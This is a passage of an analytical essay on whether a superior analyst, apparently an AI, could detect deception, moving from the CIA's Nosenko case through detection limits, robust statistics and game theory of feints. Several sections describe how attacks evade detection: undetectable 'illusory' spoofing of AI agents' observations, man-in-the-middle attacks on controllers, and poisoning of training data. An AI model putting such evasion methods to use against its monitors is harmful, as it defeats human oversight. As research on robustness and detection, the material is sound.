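James Angleton, who headed CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had served in London during the war and knew about the double-cross system and Fortitude. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (2009), the CIA historian David Robarge thinks their success was one reason Angleton later believed the Soviet Union was carrying out a deception on the same scale.

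In December 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected. He predicted the KGB would send somebody to discredit him. Six months later another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, offered the CIA his services in Geneva and described about ten of the same operations Golitsyn had. Nosenko defected in early 1964, two months after the murder of President Kennedy, and said he had personally handled the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald. He said the KGB had never had anything to do with Oswald.

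The CIA confined Nosenko that April and interrogated him as an enemy agent. (Popular accounts say that Angleton ordered this, but Robarge warns that the claim is not completely true or cannot be proved.) Heuer had followed the case from inside the CIA and later reviewed its files. His *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) describes what went wrong: the interrogators assumed that Nosenko was lying and set out to prove it. By 1967 they had an 835-page report listing hundreds of gaps and contradictions in his story.

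Some of the contradictions came from the CIA's own mistakes. Nosenko had told his first contacts about a man at the American embassy who repaired code machines. They described the man as a mechanic in their notes, and readers assumed he worked on cars. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, the CIA criticised him for changing his story. He also called himself a deputy section chief and seemed to know too little for the post, but the Russian word he used can mean something closer to an assistant.

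Nosenko did lie. He gave three dates for joining the KGB, partly to hide that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism. The interrogators took the conflicting dates as a sign that Moscow had invented his career. But a trained impostor would probably have memorised such an important date, so the inconsistency was, if anything, slight evidence that he was genuine.

The suspicion then spread to other sources. If a source confirmed part of Nosenko's story, believers in the plot took that as a sign that the source also worked for the KGB. Their theory eventually implicated about a dozen sources and required a Soviet agent high in the CIA. Heuer writes that the search for this agent damaged operations against the Soviet Union and permanently harmed the careers of several innocent officers. At one time or another, the suspects included the head of the Soviet division and the Director of Central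 Intelligence. One of Angleton's own former staff came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB asset.

A friendlier interrogation began in 1967, and the officer who conducted it concluded the next year that Nosenko was genuine. Three other officers reduced the list of anomalies to the fourteen that at least one of them thought important, and voted two to one in his favour. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, gave one officer a medal for unmasking Nosenko and, about four years later, gave another a medal for clearing him.

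The theory was more reasonable than it now sounds. The KGB had placed agents high in British and West German intelligence, and if it also had one that high in the CIA, it could have known about every CIA source in the Soviet Union. In that case, a dozen sources who agreed would have been no better evidence than one. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too, but that he came to depend far too much on Golitsyn.

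The best evidence against the theory is that KGB officers continued to defect for more than twenty years without reporting any such plot. To keep believing in it, one had to assume that these defectors were also part of the plot, or that most of the KGB did not know what the KGB was really doing. But Tennent Bagley, who had handled the case, still maintained decades later that Nosenko was a plant. Nosenko's account of Oswald also remains hard to believe, because it says the KGB showed no interest in an American who had worked with military radar. Even one of his strongest defenders at the CIA called that part of his story "incredible".

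### Would a calibrated analyst escape the paradox?

A calibrated analyst's probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives each of a large group of sources a 20 per cent chance of being under enemy control, about one in five of them will be. Such an analyst would avoid the worst of Heuer's paradox, because it would not discount every report equally. It would also avoid counting the same assumption twice. Angleton's supporters made that mistake when they judged new sources by whether they agreed that Nosenko was a plant, then treated the number of suspect sources as evidence of how large the plot was.

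A better analyst would still have suspected Nosenko in 1962, and perhaps given even odds that he was a plant. It would then have weighed what he gave away. In three of the most important cases that he and Golitsyn both described, his more detailed information allowed Western services to stop the KGB's operations. He also revealed where the KGB had hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, and a search found 52, 47 of which still worked. If each of these four disclosures was a third as probable from a plant as from a genuine defector, the odds that he was genuine would rise from even to 81 to 1.

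However, believers in the plot thought that a valuable disclosure only showed how much the KGB was willing to sacrifice. If they were right, each ratio was close to 1 and the odds should have barely moved. A superior analyst would have seen that the dispute was about how much the KGB would sacrifice to protect an agent inside the CIA, and would have looked for evidence on that question. It might have noticed, as Heuer did, that the KGB had supported its agent in West German intelligence without giving away much valuable information. This would have been evidence against the plot, though a single precedent could not settle the matter.

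So the paradox survives in a weaker form. An analyst can calculate how much to discount a report once it has estimated the chance that the source is controlled, but it needs a basis for that estimate, and counterintelligence officers rarely learn for certain whether they were right. The CIA carried out six major studies of Nosenko over 17 years without ending the argument. An analyst that almost never finds out which sources were controlled cannot easily check whether about 20 per cent of the sources it gave a 20 per cent chance of being controlled actually were.

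The deceiver may also try to raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of deception, so that the analyst rejects true information. Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected in 1960, reported that one purpose of the KGB's disinformation department was to discredit true information from sources it did not control. If Nosenko was genuine, the CIA discredited his information without Moscow having to do anything.

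After Angleton's dismissal, the CIA became too reluctant to suspect deception. Bruce found that senior operations officers in the 1980s were strongly unsympathetic to claims of strategic deception. The editor who introduced Heuer's article on Nosenko thought that clearing Nosenko had contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow. A calibrated analyst would have become more confident in Nosenko without becoming equally confident in everyone at the CIA.

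## When can no analyst detect false inputs?

No test can tell false reports from true ones better than guessing if both have the same probability distribution, meaning that a deceiver is as likely as an honest source to produce any given report or series of reports. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a perfect reasoner ends with the odds it started with. Few forgeries are that good, so it matters how much an imperfect match reveals.

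### The best possible accuracy

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the answer for a detector that must decide whether a person or a machine wrote an essay, and the same derivation covers true and planted reports. Suppose that half of all reports are planted, and that the analyst knows exactly how probable each report is from either kind of source. Its best policy is to attribute each report to whichever source was more likely to send it. It will still be wrong whenever the less likely source sent the report, and adding up those cases gives a ceiling:

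best accuracy = ½ × (1 + total variation distance)

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible report. For example, an honest scout might report "troops" 50 per cent of the time, "tracks" 30 per cent and "nothing" 20 per cent, while a scout working for the enemy reports them 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. The distance is then 0.2, so nobody can identify the enemy's scout from one report with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Certainty requires a distance of 1, which means that the two scouts have no possible report in common.

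Better analysis can raise accuracy to this ceiling but not above it. When deception is rare, even an accurate test can flag more genuine reports than planted ones. If one report in a hundred is planted, a test that correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind will flag about five genuine reports for every planted one it catches.

More reports raise the maximum accuracy an analyst can reach. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if the two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples make detection as reliable as desired. Suppose genuine agents mention the weather in 45 per cent of their reports and invented ones in 55 per cent. At best, an analyst could tell the two apart 55 per cent of the time from one report, 84 per cent from a hundred and 99.9 per cent from a thousand. A superior analyst with a large file could therefore catch a forger even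 if each report looked perfect on its own.

The forger can respond by tracking its own habits or using better tools. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) estimated that the distance between human and machine writing shrank as language models improved.

The ceiling assumes that the analyst knows what honest reports look like. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, they wrongly flagged 61 per cent as machine-written. When the experimenters had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 12 per cent. Those detectors are old, but the problem is even harder for intelligence analysts. Analysts in Berlin, for example, did not have files on many real army groups in Kent with which to compare Patton's fictitious one.

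### Illusory attacks

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who can replace the sensor readings of a software agent that has no other view of the world. They call an attack illusory if everything the victim observes has nearly the same distribution as it would without an attack. They measure the difference between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio and is zero only if the distributions are identical. The attacker does as much harm as possible while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, the attack is perfect, and the victim can do no better than guess at random whether there is an attacker.

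The victim in their model knows that somebody may attack it and can study the normal environment beforehand, but does not know which strategy the attacker will use. The attacker knows how the environment behaves and can practise against the victim. During the attack, the victim gets no independent information about how well it is doing.

They tested the idea on four standard simulated tasks. In the simplest, an agent keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The perfect attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the true position, so a pole leaning left appears to lean right. It then shows a simulation that responds correctly to the agent's actions, so the agent sees itself balancing the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

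| Task | Score with no attack | Conventional attack (detection rate) | Perfect illusory attack (detection rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 30 (3%) |
| Holding a pendulum upright | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Running | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopping | 958 | −761 (96%) | 679 (3%) |

The automatic detector also raised an alarm in about 3 per cent of runs with no attack, so it could not distinguish the perfect attacks from normal runs. Staying undetectable weakened the attack only a little in the first two tasks but a great deal in hopping, even though the perfect attack could change the agent's observations more than the conventional one. Allowing a small divergence helped the attacker a lot. A nearly perfect attack cut the hopping agent's score to −261, and the detector still almost never raised an alarm.

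Ten students then watched short videos of the pole and the pendulum. They called more than 80 per cent of the conventional attacks suspicious, but only 32 per cent of the nearly perfect illusory ones, about the same as for videos with no attack (34 per cent).

The experiments are weak evidence about a superhuman analyst because they used one detector, ten people, and victims that could not learn from experience. A better detector might well have caught the nearly perfect attacks. The detector's quality makes no difference against perfect attacks, a conclusion that comes from the mathematics rather than the experiments.

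### A small example with two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through by hand. The world is in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and the victim learns the state only from a report. They measure the victim's reward, but accuracy is easier to follow.

A trusting analyst is always right when the channel is honest. A deceiver who reported the wrong state every time would make the analyst always wrong, but "A" would arrive two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and anyone who counted the reports would notice. An analyst who realized the reports were false could reverse each one and be right again.

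The undetectable deceiver always misreports A, and misreports B half the time:

| True state | Probability that the report is "A" | Probability that the report is "B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The totals are the same as for an honest channel. An analyst that trusts the reports is right only when the state is B and the report is "B", so its accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 33 per cent.

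Staying undetectable therefore restricts the deceiver, who could otherwise reduce the analyst's accuracy to zero. The restriction is tighter if one state is rare. If an enemy attacks on one day in a thousand, it must balance every attack it hides with one false alarm to keep the frequencies right. A trusting analyst will still be right on 99.8 per cent of days, but wrong on every day of an attack.

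An analyst who knows the deceiver's rule does better. A report of "A" proves that the state is B, because the deceiver never reports "A" when the state is A. After a report of "B", the two states are equally likely. The analyst can therefore always answer B and be right 67 per cent of the time, the same as if it ignored the reports. The deception makes the reports useless for guessing the state. No deception can make an analyst who knows the rule less accurate on average than it would be without reports, because the analyst can always ignore them.

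One time in three, though, the informed analyst is still certain that the state is B, which could be valuable if the analyst had reserves to move. The deceiver could prevent this by reporting "A" at random one time in three, whatever the state. The informed analyst would then learn nothing from the reports, but a trusting analyst would be right 56 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. A deceiver that doesn't know which kind of analyst it faces has to decide whether it matters more to mislead a trusting analyst or to keep information from an informed one.

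An analyst may also suspect that the deceiver controls the channel without being sure. If it puts the chance at one in five, it should still believe the reports. If it puts the chance above one in two, it should answer B every time. No number of reports can change its estimate, because an honest channel would produce the same frequencies as a controlled one.

### Deception that survives exposure

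*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) developed the random version further. In the paper's example, a country thinks there is an even chance that its rival has a large air-defence system, and sends drones to find out. Before the drones arrive, the rival tosses a coin. If it has the system, it uses the toss to choose between using the system and letting the drones through. If it has none, it uses the toss to choose whether to borrow one. The rival then behaves the same way towards every drone.

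Whatever the drones find, and however many the country sends, the chance that the rival has its own system is still one half. Knowing the whole scheme, including the coin, doesn't help the country. Lu and colleagues also prove a minimum for the victim's loss, which depends on how often even the best guess about the truth would be wrong. In one small simulation with two equally likely sets of rules, the victim's best strategy was a compromise between them, which earned about 44 per cent less than the victim could have earned by knowing the truth.

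Attacks that no analyst can detect are called "invincible", but the victim can still do as well as it would by relying on its prior alone, and the deception may require large sacrifices. For example, a rival hiding whether it has air defences has to leave them unused half the time when it has them. When it has none, it has to borrow an air-defence system, which few countries could do.

### What breaks the result

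Perfect deceptions like these work only while the analyst has no other way to check the reports. In the two-state example, if the analyst later learns the true state in five randomly chosen cases, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one of those reports was wrong, which would expose the deceiver because an honest channel is never wrong. However, an analyst trying to predict a surprise attack may not learn any outcomes until the attack happens.

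One channel outside the deceiver's control, even a poor one, is also enough to make detection possible. Suppose an honest second source names the right state 70 per cent of the time. It agrees with an honest first channel in 70 per cent of cases, but with the deceiver's channel in only 43 per cent. Over fifty cases, that is 35 agreements compared with about 22. This kind of arithmetic underlies Jones's lemma that more channels make deception harder.

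Asking questions may help too. Schnell contrasts a finished essay with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator chooses each question after hearing the last answer. Choosing the questions never lowers the best possible accuracy and can raise it a lot. But it helps only if the deceiver cannot produce the right answers, and the simulated pole responded correctly to every move.

In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) analyse what the deceiver needs to know for this. An attacker takes over the link between an industrial plant and its controller, steers the plant towards disaster and sends back normal-looking readings. If the attacker replays old recordings, the controller can detect this by adding small secret variations to its commands, which the recordings will not reflect. An attacker who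 has learned how the plant behaves can calculate the readings those variations should produce. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their method reliably detects such an attacker only if the discrepancies caused by errors in the attacker's model are at least two to four times the controller's own error, so the controller has to know the plant better than the attacker does.

A superior analyst would have an advantage in detecting false inputs, because a deceiver must know what the truth would look like in order to imitate it. A deceiver that understands radio traffic, tides or payrolls less well than the analyst will probably get something wrong. But it only has to imitate the truth where the analyst can look, and in 1944 the Germans could not look in the villages of Kent.

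### When the deceiver controls only part of the data

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, considered a network of sensors that each report "signal" or "no signal" to a central analyst. The analyst knows what share of the sensors an enemy controls, but not which ones. An enemy that controls half the sensors can make the network worthless by having each of its sensors report the opposite of what it observes.

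To prove this, suppose each sensor observes correctly 90 per cent of the time. When there is a signal, an honest sensor reports it with probability 0.9 and an enemy sensor with probability 0.1. When there is no signal, an honest sensor reports one with probability 0.1 and an enemy sensor with probability 0.9. If half the sensors belong to the enemy, a randomly chosen report is "signal" with probability 0.5 whether or not there is a signal, so the analyst can rely only on its prior.

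If the enemy has an independent 40 per cent chance of controlling each sensor, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42. With a hundred sensors and even prior odds, the analyst would be right about 95 per cent of the time, and more often with a larger network. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a very large network remains reliable unless the enemy controls more than half of it.

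The threshold depends on the enemy having no better information than the honest sensors. If the enemy knew the truth and made its sensors always report the opposite, controlling 44 per cent of this network would be enough. An analyst who watched the same sensors for months might notice that they formed two groups that usually disagreed. But if signals were present half the time, the reports would not show which group was honest, and somebody would have to inspect a sensor.

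Similar limits apply when the analyst is estimating a quantity. In a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, most of the data comes from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and an adversary may choose the remaining fraction, *e*. If ninety honest reports of an enemy's strength average 50 divisions and ten planted ones give 150, the overall average is 60, and larger false figures could raise it without limit. The median, or middle value, moves much less, because a planted report counts only once however extreme it is.

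The deceiver does most harm to the median by putting all its false values on one side. The median then moves to the point *b*, in standard deviations from the truth, where the honest data below it makes up half of all the data:

(1 − *e*) × Φ(*b*) = ½

Φ(*b*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *b*, so *b* is the normal quantile of 1/(2(1 − *e*)).

| Share of data the deceiver controls | Worst bias of the median, in standard deviations |
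|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |
| 50% | No limit |

If honest estimates of the enemy's strength have a standard deviation of ten divisions, a deceiver who controls a tenth of all the estimates can shift the median by at most 1.4 divisions. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a formula for the error as the deceiver's share approaches one half, and the error grows slowly. Even at 49.9 per cent, the worst bias is less than three standard deviations. At 50 per cent, the deceiver can create a false cluster of estimates as large as the true one, at any value.

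Collecting more data does not reduce this bias, because the number of planted reports grows along with the number of honest ones. A cleverer formula would not help either, because the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts along with the data. Huber showed this, as Adrover and Ruiz (2025) recount in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*.

The reason is again that two different truths can produce the same data. Suppose the true value is either 0.14 standard deviations below zero or 0.14 above. A deceiver who chooses false values for a tenth of the data can make the overall distribution exactly the same in both cases. An analyst must then give the same answer in both, and will be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of them.

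Denial makes this worse. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) distinguishes a deceiver who can only add false data from one who can also remove true data. A deceiver who replaces the most inconvenient tenth of the honest reports with false ones can shift the median by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for one who can only add reports. The same concern arises when somebody plants false documents in an AI system's training data.

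The analyst rarely knows how much of the data the deceiver controls. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, found that not knowing this share hardly affects how good an estimate the analyst can make, but severely limits how confident it can be in that estimate. They assume the analyst knows only that the share is at most 5 per cent. To state a margin of error that holds in the worst case, the analyst then needs exponentially more data than if it could trust all of it, even when the deceiver has changed nothing. Halving the margin takes four times as many observations when the data are trusted, but an analyst who starts with a thousand untrusted observations needs roughly a trillion.

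### Limits of information and limits of computation

Some limits would disappear if the analyst could think for long enough. Suppose a deceiver fills a fake coded message with 1,000 random-looking bits, which a program generates from a secret 128-bit key. The program can produce only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is almost exactly 1. In principle, the analyst can therefore detect the fake nearly every time. The obvious method is to try every key, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ of them. A superior analyst might avoid the search by finding a flaw in the program. Nothing similar would work in the two-state example, because the reports there contain no trace of the deceiver.

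Diakonikolas and colleagues also found a computational limit in their problem. The method that makes the best use of the data has to examine it from every possible direction, which is infeasible when the analyst is estimating many quantities at once. Statistical query algorithms, a broad class of methods, use the data only through approximate averages. To estimate *d* quantities with a margin of error of about 1/√*m*, they need a number of steps that grows roughly as *d*ᵐ. With a hundred quantities, halving the margin by raising *m* from 2 to 8 increases the number of steps from about ten thousand to 10¹⁶.

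*High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) describes a similar gap for estimating averages from corrupted data. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) describes another for fitting a line to such data, where fast methods of this class cannot reduce the error below a fixed multiple of the corrupted share.

The proofs do not depend on any unproved assumption, but they cover only this class of algorithms, so a superior analyst might find a method outside it. Without such a method, more computing power would still help, but with a hundred quantities, each increase of 1 in *m* would need about a hundred times as much computing power.

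Limits on computation can also keep an analyst who knows the deceiver's rule from finding its best answer. In the two-state example, finding that answer takes one line of arithmetic. But Franzmeyer and colleagues show that if the attacker can base each false observation on everything that has happened so far, finding the victim's best response may be intractable even when the victim knows the attacker's strategy.

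Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American analysts were limited both by a backlog of photographs and by Indian crews' removal of evidence before dawn. A tireless analyst could have cleared the backlog in time but could not have recovered the removed evidence.

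## What happens when each side expects the other to deceive?

Suppose an attacker can strike either of two equally valuable sites, and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses by coin toss, it will find its target unguarded half the time, whatever the defender does. If the defender also chooses by coin toss, no attacker can do better than that. Game theorists call this pair of strategies an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. With *n* equally credible sites, the attacker succeeds (*n* − 1)/*n* of the time, or 90 per cent for ten sites.

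A superior analyst advising the defender can't improve on these figures. Even if it has read every file on the attacking general and knows that he plans to toss a coin, nothing it can observe before the toss will help it predict how the coin will land. The choice does have to be truly random, as with a real coin. People who try to choose at random in their heads usually fall into patterns, such as switching too often, and an analyst who had studied a general for years might then guess right 60 per cent of the time.

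Real sites are rarely equally valuable. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, modelled the Allies' choice between Calais and Normandy, with an unopposed landing at Calais worth more. If Calais is worth 1.4, Normandy is worth 1, and a landing at the guarded site is worth nothing, the attacker should choose Calais only 42 per cent of the time, because the defender should guard it 58 per cent of the time. The attacker gains 0.58 on average. If either side chose Calais more often than this, the other could exploit it.

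### Plans that already exist

Most attacks need weeks of preparation, so the attacker has to choose a target long before it strikes. An analyst can then look for traces of that choice, even if the attacker made it by tossing a coin.

The tennis player Andre Agassi noticed that his rival Boris Becker stuck out his tongue just before he served. When Becker served from one side of the court, a tongue in the middle of his lip meant a serve down the middle or at the body, and a tongue in the left corner meant a serve out wide. Becker used to tell his wife that Agassi seemed to read his mind. Choosing each serve at random would not have helped, because his tongue gave away the choice after he had made it.

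*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) analyses games in which each side prepares an action, gets an imperfect look at the other's preparations, and may then change its plan. A player who reads the opponent's plan correctly with probability *p*, and can force the contest before the opponent changes it, wins with probability *p*. If either side can refuse a contest that looks unfavourable, the result depends on how well both sides read plans. A player who is right 75 per cent of the time then wins 60 per cent of contests against one who is right 67 per cent of the time.

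Decoys reduce this advantage. Suppose a defender reads plans correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the attacker's decoy replaces the true reading in 60 per cent of cases. If the decoy always points to the wrong site, the defender's readings are right only 36 per cent of the time. A defender who doesn't suspect a decoy will therefore do worse than one who guesses, while a defender who knows about it can reverse every reading and be right 64 per cent of the time. Against a defender who knows, the attacker does best by having the decoy point to the true site about 23 per cent of the time, because the readings are then right half the time and give the defender no information.

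If decoys replace only 20 per cent of the readings, the defender is still right 72 per cent of the time, even when every decoy points the wrong way. A superior analyst might notice traces that no decoy covers, such as a railway timetable or an order for maps, so the attacker would have to fake much more. The attacker can also delay its choice, but must then prepare for both attacks until the last moment. Few armies can do that for two large invasions, and hardly any could for ten.

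### Why an enemy's message should carry no information

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. If an attacker announces that it will land at Calais, should the defender take any notice?

In equilibrium, the attacker's announcement should carry no information, as long as one side's gain is the other's loss. If it did carry some, the defender could use it to guard the right site more often, and the attacker would do better to make its announcements uninformative. A defender who knows this ignores them. Both sides then play as if there had been no announcement, and the attacker gains the same 0.58 in the Calais example.

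The result requires the attacker to make each announcement with the same probability whichever site it has chosen. Always lying would not work, because the defender could reverse the messages.

Messages can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, gives the example of a stock analyst who wants clients to do well but also wants business from the companies he rates. Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a sender reveals only a rough range in equilibrium, and that the range widens as the two sides' interests diverge. An intelligence service may therefore learn something from an ally's exaggerations, but should learn nothing from the announcements of an enemy who reasons perfectly.

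Real enemies do fool each other with messages that take almost no resources to send, and they often use the lie to win the less valuable target. The Allies pretended they would land at Calais, then landed at Normandy. If they thought the Germans would believe a false story, why didn't they pretend to be going to Normandy and land at Calais, the more valuable target?

### Lies among ordinary reasoners

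Crawford argues that most people reason only a few steps ahead. Game theorists call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps. The reasoning starts from the plain meaning of the message, and each further step is the best reply to an opponent who reasons one step less.

| Steps | What the attacker does | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Announces the true target | Believes the message |
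| 1 | Lies, expecting belief | Reverses the message, expecting a lie |
| 2 | Tells the truth, expecting the defender to reverse it | Believes the message, expecting the truth |
| 3 | Lies, expecting belief | Reverses the message, expecting a lie |

In a famous episode of the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape along an easy main road or the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, sets an ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires that reveal it, because he expects Cao Cao to disbelieve them. Cao Cao knows the military texts, which recommend a show of force where one is weak, so he takes the fires for a bluff, goes that way and is caught.

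Crawford reads the story as showing that Kongming reasoned one step further than Cao Cao. But reasoning further is not always safer. Cao Cao would have escaped if he had reasoned one step less and believed the fires, or one step more and expected the double bluff. Against an opponent like this, a superior analyst's ability to reason many steps ahead helps only if the analyst also knows how many steps the opponent takes.

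Crawford's 2003 model mixes these step-by-step reasoners with "sophisticated" players, who know how common each type is and choose their best strategy accordingly. They don't know which type they are facing. An example shows why lies can work even though the sophisticated defenders understand them. (It uses the same values for the two beaches, but the shares of each type are invented.)

| Attackers | Share | Defenders | Share |
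|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 60% | Believe the message | 45% |
| Tell the truth | 20% | Reverse the message | 15% |
| Sophisticated | 20% | Sophisticated | 40% |

All the step-by-step attackers land at Calais, the more valuable target, because they think they can predict how the defender will respond to their message. A sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" therefore guards Calais, because only liars send that message. If the defender hears "Calais", the attacker is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will land there, or a sophisticated player, who will land in Normandy. Guarding Calais is still better, because the defender would lose more from an undefended landing there.

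A sophisticated attacker knows all this, so it announces Calais and lands in Normandy. This succeeds against both the believers and the sophisticated defenders, who make up 85 per cent of all defenders, and gains 0.85 on average. Announcing Normandy and landing at Calais would succeed only against the believers and gain 0.63. Both lies gain more than the 0.58 the attacker would get without messages, but the first gains the most, even though Normandy is the smaller prize. The sophisticated defenders believe nothing false, but they accept an occasional loss in Normandy to avoid larger losses at Calais.

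The advantage of lying disappears when sophisticated players are common on both sides, even if they are not a majority. They then randomise so that no message is worth following or reversing, and every type of attacker gains 0.58, the same as if nobody could send messages. In an earlier presentation of the model, Crawford (2001) gave the conditions for each outcome. If liars outnumber truth-tellers by three to one, and believers outnumber reversers by the same ratio, lying stops giving an advantage once about 26 per cent of attackers and 44 per cent of defenders are sophisticated. But if more than 58 per cent of defenders believe what they hear, a sophisticated attacker should feint at Normandy and take Calais.

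The model explains why a lie that takes little effort can succeed and why the liar settles for less. But nobody has measured what share of general staffs would believe an enemy's message and what share would assume the opposite, so a historian could choose shares that make the model fit almost any battle. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence for this kind of reasoning.

Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and told a receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, but in one version the sender did best if the receiver chose a number two higher. In equilibrium, receivers would have ignored every message and chosen 3. In practice, senders exaggerated but still tended to report higher numbers when the true number was higher, and receivers believed them more than they should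 have. A receiver who knew how people lie could have discounted the claims correctly and learned something from them. A superior analyst should therefore not assume that human enemies play the equilibrium, because the analyst would then ignore the information in their lies.

People also fail to ask why an opponent is making them an offer. In a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, which Crawford also describes, two players each had partial information about which of three states was true, and a bet went ahead only if both accepted. Each player could have worked out, in at most three steps, that they should refuse any bet the other would accept, so there should have been no bets. Half of the subjects bet anyway. Analysts who find a lost war plan similarly need to ask why they were able to find it. Machines should find three steps of this reasoning easy.

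### A target that everyone knows is superior

Suppose every attacker faces the same sophisticated defender, and the shares of each type of attacker stay as they were in the example. The defender always guards Calais. It defeats all the liars and truth-tellers and loses only to the sophisticated 20 per cent of attackers, so its average loss is 0.2. That is much lower than the 0.58 it would lose if nobody sent messages and both sides played the equilibrium.

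However, a sophisticated attacker beats this defender every time. The defender chooses its strategy to suit a mostly naive population, so anyone who understands it can predict what it will do. If sophisticated attackers became common, the defender would have to randomise as well. If all attackers were sophisticated, its average loss would be 0.58, nearly three times as high, even though its ability had not changed.

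Attackers would have good reason to become sophisticated. Crawford suggests that sophisticated players tend to spread because they do better than the others, until they are common enough that every type does equally well. Armies that repeatedly lost to a famous superhuman analyst would stop sending it clever messages and start choosing their moves at random. The analyst would have made lies that take little effort useless, but when an attacker chose at random and left no trace, it would still guess wrong about as often as any other competent defender.

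A superior analyst might therefore prefer to keep its ability secret. Enemies who think they face an ordinary staff will keep telling lies that would fool one, and the analyst can learn a lot from those lies. The secret is hard to keep, because the analyst's successes would gradually reveal its ability to them.

### Feints that cost something

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models deceptions that use up real resources. It introduces the model with two examples, the Normandy landings and a pipeline built in 1879. A group of Pennsylvania oil producers built the 110-mile pipeline to escape Standard Oil, which dominated oil transport there. They surveyed false routes so that Standard would not know where to block them, and the pipeline took the company by surprise.

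In the military version, an attacker divides its force between two sites, one of which is more important. The defender, whose force is the same size, gets a signal about which site most of the attacking force is heading for, then divides its own force. The signal may be wrong. Unlike cheap talk, though, it must carry some information when the defender prefers to spread its risks. If the defender ignored it, the attacker would stop wasting troops on a feint and send them all to the real target. The signal would then be right, and the defender should follow it.

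The best feint depends on the defender's sensors. If they are poor, the attacker always makes a small feint and keeps most of its force for the real attack. If they are good, a small feint fools nobody, and a large feint every time would also fail because the defender would learn to guard the other site. The attacker therefore randomises between sending everything to the real target and using more than half its force as a diversion while attacking with the rest. Hendricks and McAfee compare the large feint to a play in American football in which the blockers and running backs go one way while the quarterback jogs the other way with the ball.

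Better sensors do not always help the defender. The table covers the case where only one site matters. It shows the attacker's average advantage in troops at that site, as a share of its whole force.

| Quality of the defender's signal | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|
| Almost worthless | 50% |
| Chance of naming a site equals the share of the force sent there | 0% |
| Almost always names the site with the larger force | 25% |

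When sensors are moderately good, the attacker must divert a very large share of its force to make a feint convincing. When they are almost perfect, it can be nearly certain of making them point to the wrong site by sending slightly more than half its force there, which leaves almost half for the real attack. Once sensors are good enough for this kind of feint, any further improvement helps the attacker.

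This result depends on a signal that shows only which force is larger. An analyst who could count the troops at both sites would recognise an all-out attack because the other site would be empty. The attacker would then have to split its force every time to keep the analyst uncertain. For a superior analyst, a rough count of both forces could be more useful than near-certainty about which is larger.

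Crawford also objects that Fortitude's deceptions mostly took few resources compared with an invasion, so he thinks they were closer to talk than to a real division of forces. He adds that the basic model treats the two sites as symmetrical, so it cannot explain why the Allies feinted at Calais instead of Normandy. The model seems more useful for deceptions that tie up ships, aircraft or divisions that the deceiver needs elsewhere.

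### Persuading a judge who knows the rules

A deceiver can sometimes influence a perfect reasoner without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent.

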